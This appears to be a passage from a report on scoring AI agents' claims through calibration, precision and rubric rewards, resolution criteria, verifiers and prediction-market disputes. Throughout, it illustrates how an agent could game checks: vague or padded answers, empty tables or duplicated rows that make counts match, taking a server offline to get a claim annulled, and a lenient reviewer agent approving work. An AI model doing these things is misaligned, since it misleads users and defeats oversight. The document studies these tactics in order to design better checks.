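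The grader must treat a hedged answer such as "I think it was September 30" as a full answer. If it gave the answer 1 point when right but deducted nothing when wrong, adding "I think" would remove all the risk, and training would teach the model to add it to every guess. A reply too vague to mark, such as "around the usual time", should score no higher than "I don't know". It should arguably score slightly lower, because a user could mistake it for information.

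### Broader claims with a guarantee

A grader can reward the season only if the model knows when to retreat to it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method for choosing how specific an answer should be:

1. They sample 100 answers to a question from a small model, Llama 3 8B.
2. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The largest group becomes the main answer.
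3. Starting from the main answer, the method builds nested sets by adding the groups closest in meaning. If the main answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if more samples said 2016.
4. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that should cover everything in the set and exclude the other answers, such as "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020".
5. The researchers use questions with known answers to decide what share of the samples a set must cover.

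The last step is necessary because a set that covers 80% of a model's samples may be right much less than 80% of the time. For each possible share, the researchers test the hypothesis that the resulting claims are wrong more often than a chosen limit, and they keep only the shares for which they can reject it. If the limit is 20% errors and the test allows a 5% risk of a mistake, the chosen share has at most a 5% chance of producing an error rate above 20%. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to each claim.

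On questions not used in this step, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower end, so the claims were not much safer than the researchers had asked for. Simply telling the small model to be less specific worked worse, because it often replaced names with "someone" or "something" regardless of how uncertain it was.

However, the guarantee covers only whether claims are true. Jiang and colleagues deliberately used a loss that doesn't penalize generality, so a claim broad enough to be always true would satisfy any limit. They report that their method gave a small model higher accuracy than GPT-4o on a set of hard questions, but under this loss a model can gain accuracy by being less specific.

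The rewritten claims can also become impossible to check. The researchers trained a model to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence, and gave it the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. For moderate confidence, it wrote that Díaz was born in 1994, which is less precise but easy to check. For higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which can't be checked because nobody could say which dates it rules out.

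### Paying for precision

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a score that does penalize generality. A wrong answer loses 1 point and no answer scores 0. A right answer earns more the further it narrows down the possibilities. For a date that the answer places within an interval of w years, the reward is

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365)

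An interval of a thousand years earns nothing and a single day earns 1. A year earns log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.539. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day someone died, 95% sure of the year and certain of the century:

| Answer | Points if right | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| Year | 0.539 | 0.46 |
| Century | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |

The year is the best answer, and naming only the century would leave out information the model has. An answer worth G points beats abstaining if its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + G). Broader answers earn fewer points, so they need a higher chance of being right: more than 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century.

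Ellinger and Groh used this score only to evaluate models. For training, they sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most specific date on which at least 16 agreed. If the samples gave different birthdays for Einstein but all in 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If fewer than 16 agreed even on the century, it learned to say "I don't know". The table compares the trained models with the originals on dates. It also shows a crude alternative that shortened all the original model's dates to the same level of precision. The researchers picked that level afterwards to give the highest score, which meant the century for LFM and the year for the others.

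| Model | Right: original | Right: shortened | Right: trained | Score: original | Score: shortened | Score: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 87% | 56% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 70% | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 63% | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Shortening every date gave the highest accuracy for all four models, but the score for precision changed the ranking. On that score, training clearly beat shortening for Ministral. Training also scored higher for Qwen, but the difference was smaller and could be chance. LFM's two scores were almost equal, and Gemma did worse with training than with shortening. On birthplaces and places of death, training clearly beat shortening for LFM and Qwen.

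These gains depend heavily on the penalty for errors, so whether training helped depends on how much a user minds being misled. When Ellinger and Groh rescored the answers with 0 instead of −1 for an error, training lowered Qwen's score on dates and all four models' scores on places.

Training on agreement can also preserve mistakes that all the samples share. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898, so the trained model confidently gave that year too.

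The penalty for a general answer is harder to set when a question has no natural scale, such as who wrote a book. For these questions, Ellinger and Groh ranked any right answer above an abstention and any abstention above a wrong answer, and used detail only to choose between two right answers. Under this rule, a generic answer such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not, because it was never wrong and the models' more precise answers could not make up for their errors.

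### Leaving out doubtful facts

In longer answers, a model can omit a doubtful fact instead of stating it more broadly. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user request a minimum share of correct facts in a biography. To create training examples, they split a model's biographies into separate facts and asked the model how likely each was to be true. They then removed the least likely facts until the rest met the requested share, and trained Mistral 7B on the shortened biographies.

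| Requested share of correct facts | Biographies that met it: no instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but the instruction alone did not. The trained model still failed to meet each request at least three quarters of the time. It met the strictest request most often, perhaps because that request led it to write much less.

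A biography with a single obvious fact would satisfy any of these requests, so the researchers also measured how informative each biography was by counting its facts, right or wrong. At similar levels of accuracy, the trained model generally included more facts. But the count gives an obvious fact the same weight as a revealing one, so an agent could raise it by replacing one doubtful date with several generic truths.

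### Rewarding what the user needs

A reward can discourage true but generic statements if the grader knows what the answer should contain. Developers often list the expected points in a rubric, give each a weight, and reward the weighted share that an answer covers. Suppose a rubric for a migration report has four equally weighted points: how many tables have moved, how many rows have moved, whether the comparison job passed, and what remains to be done. A report consisting only of "The migration is largely complete" covers none of them and scores zero.

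Coverage alone doesn't discourage padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a measure of precision in a reward called FORK. A grader splits the answer into sentences and matches them to the points in the rubric. Each point has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so three sentences repeating the same point get a third each. The grader sets a minimum credit, and a sentence below it counts as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. In its simplest form, the reward is

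2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose the migration report gives the numbers of tables and rows in two sentences, then adds "The migration is largely complete" and "Backups are important". It covers two of the four facts the user needs, and only two of its four sentences state those facts, so coverage and precision are both 50% and the reward is 0.5. Deleting the last two sentences raises the reward to 0.67, and replacing them with the two missing facts raises it to 1. The all-or-nothing factuality reward also removed the incentive to pad, but it gave no credit for including what the user needed.

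Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with different rewards. GPT-5.4 then graded the results and compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length, compared with original | Preferred to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with new points added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% |
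| Coverage, with two general points on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage alone made answers almost four times as long, and the judge nearly always preferred the original model's answers. Adding rubric penalties for padding and errors barely helped. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and had more than twice the precision of coverage-only training. A reward based on the grader's overall preference produced answers that were almost as popular as FORK's but covered less.

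FORK is weakest at judging what is necessary. On this, the grader used in training had a correlation of only 0.53 with stronger models, compared with 0.70 on factual correctness. A model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Vague rubrics would also give credit to vague answers, since "The migration is largely complete" arguably satisfies a point such as "describes progress".

A rubric's author may also fail to foresee something important. Suppose an agent has written a perfect four-sentence report and then discovers that its script deleted some customer records. If no point in the rubric concerns lost data, a fifth sentence disclosing the deletion counts as unnecessary. Precision falls to 80% and the reward from 1 to 0.89, so the agent earns less reward for telling the user. A rubric for agents' reports therefore needs a point that rewards disclosing unexpected problems, even though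 graders will find such a point harder to apply.

### Matching remedies to escapes

| Way of escaping a bad score | Remedy | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a fixed question too vaguely to score | Default loss | Questions the agent chooses itself |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Stated price of an error | Half-answers without a set value |
| Giving a broader answer than necessary | Points for precision | Subjects without a natural scale |
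| Padding with generic truths or omitting details | Coverage and necessity | Details missing from the rubric |

Conformal Linguistic Calibration isn't in the table because it doesn't penalize any of these escapes. It helps a model find a broader claim that is likely to be true, but it still needs a precision score to keep that claim from becoming too broad.

The right remedy for an unfalsifiable sentence depends on where it appears. If a user asks for the probability that the migration will finish on Friday and the agent replies, "It could still run into problems," the scorer can assign the default loss. If the same sentence follows a clear forecast, the default doesn't apply, but a necessity reward can discourage it as padding. Claims whose conditions rarely occur need a different fix, which is to give every action some chance of being chosen and weight the scores by the inverse of that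 chance.

For a migration report, a user could combine two of the remedies. The user would require a probability for each of a few fixed questions, apply the default loss to those forecasts, and use a rubric for the rest of the text, where the agent describes its work. Both remedies depend on the user deciding what to ask before the agent writes its report.

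## Writing resolution criteria in advance

A user who asks an agent for a probability also has to decide, before anyone knows the result, what will count as a yes. Forecasting sites have the most practice at this, because thousands of strangers are scored against the same few sentences. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

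### The parts of a criterion

Any word that decides the outcome needs a definition. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which could happen months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from animal cells. By late 2021 the bettors needed an arbiter because they had not defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant".

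Metaculus also advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, as in a question about when a losing candidate will "concede". People under pressure choose vaguer words, and forecasters then argue about whether those words count. For the same reason, "the agent reports that the task is complete" is a poor criterion for completion.

Numerical criteria need an exact threshold. "Above 40%" and "at least 40%" resolve differently if the result is exactly 40%, and rounding can move a figure across the threshold. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, doesn't round, so 1.011 counts as greater than 1.01, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

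As the migration report showed, a deadline needs a time zone. Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time by default, and Metaculus uses UTC. A start date can matter too. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already done so before the question opened, and the question ended without a yes or no.

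The criterion should name a source, and the author has to decide whether the claim is about what the source reports or about what is true. Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the truth unless the author says otherwise, and it tries to replace a source that stops working. If the author names a fallback, that choice isn't left to a resolver who may already know what each replacement would show. The source should also be quick to check. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* reject most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

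Sources can revise the figures they publish. If a statistics office reports unemployment of 4.0% in July and corrects it to 4.1% in September, a claim that unemployment would be above 4.0% is false by the first figure and true by the second. Good Judgment Open uses the first published figure unless it is obviously wrong. For example, when a United Nations agency published a figure for Pakistan that was a thousand times too high, the site asked the agency for a correction.

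A conditional claim needs a way to check its condition. The study by Bosse and colleagues, the FutureSearch team that automated question writing, included a question about what US states would do "if a federal government shutdown occurs between October 15 and December 31, 2025". A shutdown had begun on October 1 and was still going on October 15. The question's title doesn't settle whether that shutdown "occurs" in the period, so the resolution criteria have to.

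Finally, the author should list the grounds for annulment. Without a list, a resolver decides whether to cancel a claim after seeing who would gain. Metaculus doesn't score a question if it is "ambiguous", meaning nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled", meaning the facts are clear but the question's wording or an assumption behind it has failed. It also warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve as no. If such a question can only resolve as yes or be annulled, the best forecast is always 100%, because the forecast is scored only when the answer is yes.

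### The migration report, part by part

The opening example was "The data migration should be largely complete by Friday; I'm fairly confident." The short repair gave it an event, a deadline and a probability. A full set of criteria also covers what happens if something goes wrong with the check.

| Part | Original report | Rewritten claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | "The data migration", "complete" | For each table on the list the user approved on December 7, the old and new databases hold the same number of rows |
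| Threshold | "Largely" | All 200 tables |
| Deadline | "By Friday" | 17:00 UTC on Friday, December 11, 2026 |
| Source | None | The log of the comparison job, run on copies of both databases saved at the deadline |
| Fallback | None | If the job crashes, an engineer counts the rows in the same copies |
| Revised data | None | The first complete run counts, unless the job itself had a fault |
| Condition | None | The old server stays online until the deadline, according to its own log |
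| Annulment | None | The condition fails, the user changes the list of tables, or the saved copies are lost |
| Probability | "Fairly confident" | 85% |

Under this condition, an agent that expected to fail could take the old server offline to have its claim annulled, so the condition should apply only to outages that the agent didn't cause.

Writing nine lines for every sentence in a report would be tedious. Forecasting sites avoid this by setting defaults for time zones, revisions and rounding, which apply unless a question's writer overrides them. A user could set similar defaults for all of an agent's reports, and each claim would then need only an event, a threshold, a deadline and a probability.

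The rewritten claim loses some of the original's meaning. "Largely complete" meant that little work would remain, whereas the new claim is false if 199 tables match and the last is one row short. The agent could restore the lost meaning by adding a second claim, such as a 97% chance that at least 190 tables match.

Matching row counts also don't prove that the rows contain the right data. An agent could make the counts match by duplicating some rows to replace others it had lost. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can miss what its author wanted to know, and this would be one. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a table's contents, would catch it. The user could also state the purpose of the claim, such as finding out whether it is safe to switch off the old database. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends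 that intent guide the resolution when the wording turns out to be ambiguous.

### A research finding

Suppose an agent summarizes a paper by Bosse and colleagues by writing, "Breaking questions into subquestions significantly improves AI forecasts." In the study, an agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then used those forecasts to answer the main question. Its average Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions.

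The word "significantly" needs a definition. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of their questions to see how much the result depended on the choice of questions. The subquestions helped in 94.4% of the resamples. The paper's abstract calls the improvement significant, but a reader who requires 95% would disagree. The research on subquestions also took place two days after the research on the main questions, so newer information might explain part of the improvement.

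A claim about what the experiment found can be checked by recalculating the scores. The agent's sentence is more general, so testing it takes new data. A resolvable version might be:

"If someone reruns Bosse and colleagues' published method on 500 new questions by 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2027, using the same models and doing all research on the same day, the average Brier score will be at least 0.005 lower with subquestions than without."

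The claim would be resolved from the first results the new team publishes, with a recalculation from the team's raw forecasts as the fallback. Later corrections would count only if they fixed a plain error in the calculation. If nobody finished a rerun in time, the claim would be annulled, so the agent's user should find someone willing to do a rerun before relying on the claim.

The threshold strongly affects the probability. If we take the first result at face value and assume the new questions are equally noisy, subquestions have roughly an 87% chance of helping at all in the rerun, but only a 69% chance of helping by at least 0.005. If an agent wrote "improves" without a number, its claim could mean either.

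The rewritten claim covers only two models from 2025 and one way of producing questions, whereas the original was about AI forecasting in general. A success wouldn't show that newer models benefit, so a reader who cares about newer models would need a separate claim.

### A forecast

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* rewrites a question in two steps. It first replaces "Will Congress do a good job?" with whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. This adds a threshold and a date, but polls differ, and there may be no new poll on that day. The second rewrite therefore uses the first update to the *New York Times* approval tracker after December 1.

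The question is still missing a few parts. The author could add that "after December 1" means from 00:00 UTC on December 2, that a second named polling average will replace the tracker if the tracker closes, and that later corrections don't count. The author could also say that the question will be annulled if neither source publishes anything by December 31. The question isn't conditional, so it doesn't need a condition clause.

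A question about Congress's popularity doesn't measure whether Congress is doing a good job, because Congress might pass a valuable but unpopular law or become popular by doing nothing. Metaculus, like Tetlock, suggests asking several specific questions instead. To forecast whether the US will decline as a world power, for example, it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. Forecasters could still disagree about how much each outcome matters, but they would know which ones had happened.

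### Whether precise criteria measure the wrong thing

Each rewrite replaces something the user cares about with something easier to check. Critics can reasonably object that this produces an exact score for the wrong thing, and research on coding agents partly supports this objection.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real open-source software and automated tests decide whether each fix works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. Some patches were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem.

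Criteria can also be precise but wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated review found that 200 of the tasks were broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI explains that programmers had written many of these tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

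These findings are a reason to choose criteria carefully, but vague criteria wouldn't have done better. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which patches were human-written, and they approved only 68% of the 47. Judging code by an unwritten standard therefore produces inconsistent results too. METR could measure the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers only because both had definite outcomes.

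A criterion can also specify who will judge the outcome rather than what they must find. "A maintainer will accept this patch by 17:00 UTC on Friday: 60%" is resolvable because everyone can see whether the maintainer accepted it. The maintainer can consider style, side effects and anything else that a test would miss, but the agent's score then depends partly on that maintainer's taste.

Good Judgment Open asks some broad questions in ordinary language and reserves the right to decide the outcome itself. It argues that a war or a political crisis can unfold in many ways, so a question about one precisely defined scenario may miss the event that people were worried about. This approach is reasonable when the event matters and most possible outcomes would be easy to judge, but forecasters then have to predict the site's judgment as well as the event.

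Resolution criteria do the most harm when people forget what the criteria leave out. Metaculus tells its moderators to check that a question's headline doesn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its criteria. By this standard, an agent whose comparison job finds that all row counts match should report that, and not that the migration succeeded.

### Producing criteria by machine

Writing good criteria takes time, which limits how many claims anyone can score. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a system that uses web-searching AI agents to write forecasting questions and later resolve them, and reported the results in January 2026.

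The system started with 2,500 seed texts, made up of 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves when asked for topics. For each seed, an agent researched the subject on the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, giving 14,073 drafts. Without web search, models invented sources and proposed questions that events had already settled, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organizers had already moved it to 2026.

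A second agent then refined each draft by defining the terms, adding start and end dates, and finding a source that would exist on December 31, 2025. It was advised to replace a broad event with a specific sign of it, for example by asking whether China or Taiwan would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours instead of whether they would go to war. "Missile" is much easier to define than "war", but a naval blockade or an invasion without missiles wouldn't count.

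Separate agents checked each refined question:

| Check | What the agent judged | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Would more research and better judgment improve the forecast? | "Great" on a four-step scale |
| Ambiguity | Would informed people agree on the outcome? | "Great" on a four-step scale |
| Resolvability | Could an AI agent find the answer? | "Very certainly yes", meaning above 95% |
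| Triviality | How likely is a yes? | None in the end |

The researchers planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that they kept them. After they applied the other checks and removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about one in nine of the drafts.

Professional forecasters reviewed 149 of the survivors. They rejected 12 (8.1%) as flawed and 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting. The paper lists 122 (75.2%) as accepted, but these three counts add up to 159. The percentages are consistent with 112 acceptances, so 122 is probably a misprint.

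In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. In the end, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and five were annulled. All five annulments came from the Opus agent. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

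One question was whether a US government department would list any road safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini checked the current page, found that it had been updated during that period, and gave an answer. Opus either determined that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The automatic resolver had made four mistakes: one false yes, one false no and two missed annulments. Three questions needed annulment, one because a government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because their named sources didn't publish the necessary figures. All three had passed the ambiguity and resolvability checks.

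From these counts, the researchers estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment and that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time. Both estimates are slightly above the raw 3% and 4% because the researchers assumed at the start that every rate was equally likely. They compare the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% at Metaculus.

The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that the machine writes better criteria than people. With only 100 questions checked, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 8.4%, a range that includes the Metaculus figure. FutureSearch's questions also all ended within about three months, while Metaculus asks about events decades away and notes that distant questions are harder to word. The FutureSearch figure also covers only the one-ninth of drafts that survived. A machine can easily discard most of its drafts, but an agent reporting on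 its work can't discard a claim just because the user's question is hard to word.

Skill seems to improve scores on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. A forecaster who always gave 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21.

The remaining errors are probably concentrated in questions that require filling in a database's search form or confirming that an obscure event did not happen, since the agents had trouble with both. If the US attacked Greenland, it would be widely reported, so finding no reports is good evidence that it didn't. Finding no reports of five new names on a sanctions list is much weaker evidence that they weren't added. A claim about an agent's own work can have the same weakness. For example, scoring "No customer records were lost" requires a source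 that would show a loss if there had been one.

### Acceptance checks for completed work

For claims about finished work, users can set acceptance checks, which are conditions the work must meet before they accept it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* why the person or model writing the checks shouldn't see the work first. They built a verifier for agents that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. The verifier examines an agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded.

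In early versions, a model wrote the criteria and scored the agent in a single step, and it tended to write lenient criteria to suit what the agent could do. The researchers therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone, then score the agent in a separate step.

Criteria written from the task alone had other faults. Some included requirements that nobody had asked for. When a user wanted a live music event and songs by the artists, the model also required ticket information and web links. Other criteria deducted points several times for one mistake. In another task, an agent had to find the net worth of the boy band member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the search that followed.

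Some tasks contain conditions, such as "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic". The verifier marks both options as conditional in advance. It then uses the screenshots to check which condition held, whether or not the agent succeeded, and leaves the option that doesn't apply out of the score.

The verifier also judges the agent's conduct and the result separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a password gets full marks for conduct and fails on the result. "I'm 90% confident in my work" could refer to either, so whoever writes an acceptance check has to specify which one the probability applies to.

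Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier and two earlier ones against human judgments of whether each task had succeeded. Each cell below gives the figure for 140 tasks judged by the researchers' own annotators, then the figure for 106 tasks judged by outside annotators.

| Verifier | Model | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
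| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| New verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The new verifier accepted far fewer failures than the other verifiers did, even when they used the same model. The researchers attribute roughly half of the improvement in agreement with people to the design of the criteria, but they changed many things and didn't isolate the effect of writing the criteria first.

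A strict verifier can still distort a calibration test. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success on every task and succeeds 80% of the time. With the error rates from the first set of tasks, the new verifier would count only about 55% of its attempts as successes, making the agent look badly overconfident. WebVoyager with GPT-4o would make a weak agent look underconfident. If the agent correctly estimated a 30% success rate, the verifier would count about 54% of its attempts as successes. Anyone using an automatic verifier to test calibration therefore needs to estimate its false positive and false negative rates on a sample of the agent's own tasks.

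No list written in advance covers everything an agent might do wrong. One agent was asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. The verifier looks for such side effects in a separate step after the task. A user could prepare for them with a general check, such as "the agent changed nothing outside the new database", which doesn't require guessing what the agent might change.

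### Who should write the criteria

An agent that writes its own criteria can choose easy ones. For example, it might predict with 99% confidence that all 200 tables will exist in the new database by Friday. The claim is precise and resolvable, but the agent could make it true by creating 200 empty tables.

The agent can still help write the criteria, because it may know better than the user where the work could fail. In March 2026, Anthropic described one way to use this knowledge. Before a coding agent wrote each part of a program, it proposed what it would build and how to test it. A second agent reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. For one part of a program for making video games, they settled on 27 criteria. The second agent then tested the finished software, and the part failed if it missed any criterion.

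Anthropic's account is based on a few projects and doesn't measure how much the agreements helped. In one comparison, a single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. But the full system also had a planning agent and repeated rounds of testing, so the better result can't be credited to the criteria alone.

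A second agent may be too lenient. In Anthropic's early runs, the reviewer found real problems, then rationalized approving the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same risk when they agree on criteria, so the user should read them before work starts. For the migration, the most valuable criterion may be one that neither agent had a reason to propose, such as "every customer record in the old database is also in the new one".

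## Deciding the outcome when the criteria are disputed

Someone still has to apply the criteria, and may have to apply them to an outcome nobody foresaw. Suppose that by Friday's deadline the agent has split one of the 200 tables into two, which together hold the right number of rows. The criteria compare row counts for each table on the user's list but don't cover a table that has been split.

Prediction markets produce many such cases, because anyone holding a losing contract has a reason to look for another reading of the rules. For example, the US prediction market Kalshi offered a contract on whether a particular Claude model would be "the top-ranked AI model" at 10:00 on April 30, 2026. The rule gave an exact time, but as *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out, it didn't name a ranking, so Kalshi had to choose one.

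Even when a term is defined, applying the definition can require judgment. Kalshi's rival Polymarket had a market on whether the US would invade Venezuela, and defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The outcome therefore depended on US intentions as well as events. In January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured its president, and the US announced that it would run the country, though it later backed away from this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the market resolved as no, because the US didn't quite seem to be trying to control territory.

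Naming a source doesn't always ensure a correct outcome. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to decide a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured, and the market resolved as yes. The institute later said it had not approved the change.

### Whether Cardi B performed

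Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket could bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform there. According to the law firm Steptoe, trading volume exceeded $47 million in Kalshi's market on the show's performers and $10 million in Polymarket's. During Bad Bunny's halftime show, Cardi B appeared briefly in the background, dancing and mouthing the lyrics. She had no microphone or instrument, and nobody could hear her sing.

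Polymarket decided that being there live and in person was enough, and paid the traders who had bet on yes. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", but Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung. It froze trading and used a clause that lets it settle ambiguous cases at its discretion. It paid out at the last market price, which was 74 cents for each "no" contract and 26 cents for each "yes" contract. A trader who had bet on yes complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

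A forecaster who gave Cardi B a 26% chance of performing would have a Brier score of 0.55 if scored by Polymarket's resolution of yes, and 0.07 if Kalshi had resolved the question as no. If the scorer treated Kalshi's 26 cents as an outcome of 0.26, the forecaster would have a perfect score of 0.

Kalshi's definition was the more detailed one, and it would have been enough if Cardi B had only danced. It failed because it didn't cover mouthing the words. Both platforms could have used this rule:

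"Cardi B performs if viewers of the official halftime broadcast can hear her sing or rap live, or see her play an instrument. Dancing, appearing on stage and mouthing lyrics do not count. If the broadcast leaves this unclear, the answer is no."

Both markets would then have resolved as no. A rule that counted any live appearance on stage would have resolved both as yes, and would have worked just as well if traders knew about it. Steptoe advises platforms to test their rules against surprise appearances and partial participation before trading opens, and a guest cameo is easy to foresee at a halftime show.

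### Challenges and votes on Polymarket

Kalshi's staff decide its outcomes. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote, in a process that Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed from blockchain records. In current versions, it usually works as follows:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up money as a bond.
2. Others have a fixed period, often a few hours, to challenge the proposal with a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposed outcome stands.
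3. A first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a new round.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have committed.

Only about 1% of the 159,447 proposals in Nechepurenko's data were challenged. After a second challenge, settlement typically took about three to four days. Many challenges are routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half concerned proposals made too early.

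Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. This rewards voting for the true answer if everyone expects the others to do so, but each voter really has to predict how the others will vote. A voter who is sure that the answer is no, but thinks most votes will go to yes, should expect to lose tokens by voting honestly.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US before April, with about $7 million in trading volume. No agreement existed, but supporters of yes argued their case while few people were voting. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Polymarket employee recommended no with two minutes left to vote. Voters usually follow such recommendations, but this one came too late for them to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to yes. Yes won with 99% of the vote.

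Liu and colleagues point out that such a vote has no independent check. They propose letting anyone who puts up a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take tokens from voters who backed a false outcome and use them to compensate traders. This would help when the facts are clear, as they were with the mineral deal, but a reviewer of the Cardi B question would have faced the same unclear word as the voters did.

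A few people also hold much of the voting power. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. In June 2026, Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders had half the voting power. They and the other holders had to decide whether an interim US-Iran agreement met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities.

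Some voters have also bet on the outcome. Barron's (2026) checked a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that had gone to a vote. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and all of these voters chose the outcome that would pay them. According to The Defiant's summary, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found a voter with a financial stake in about one in five disputes. The two investigations covered different sets of cases, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

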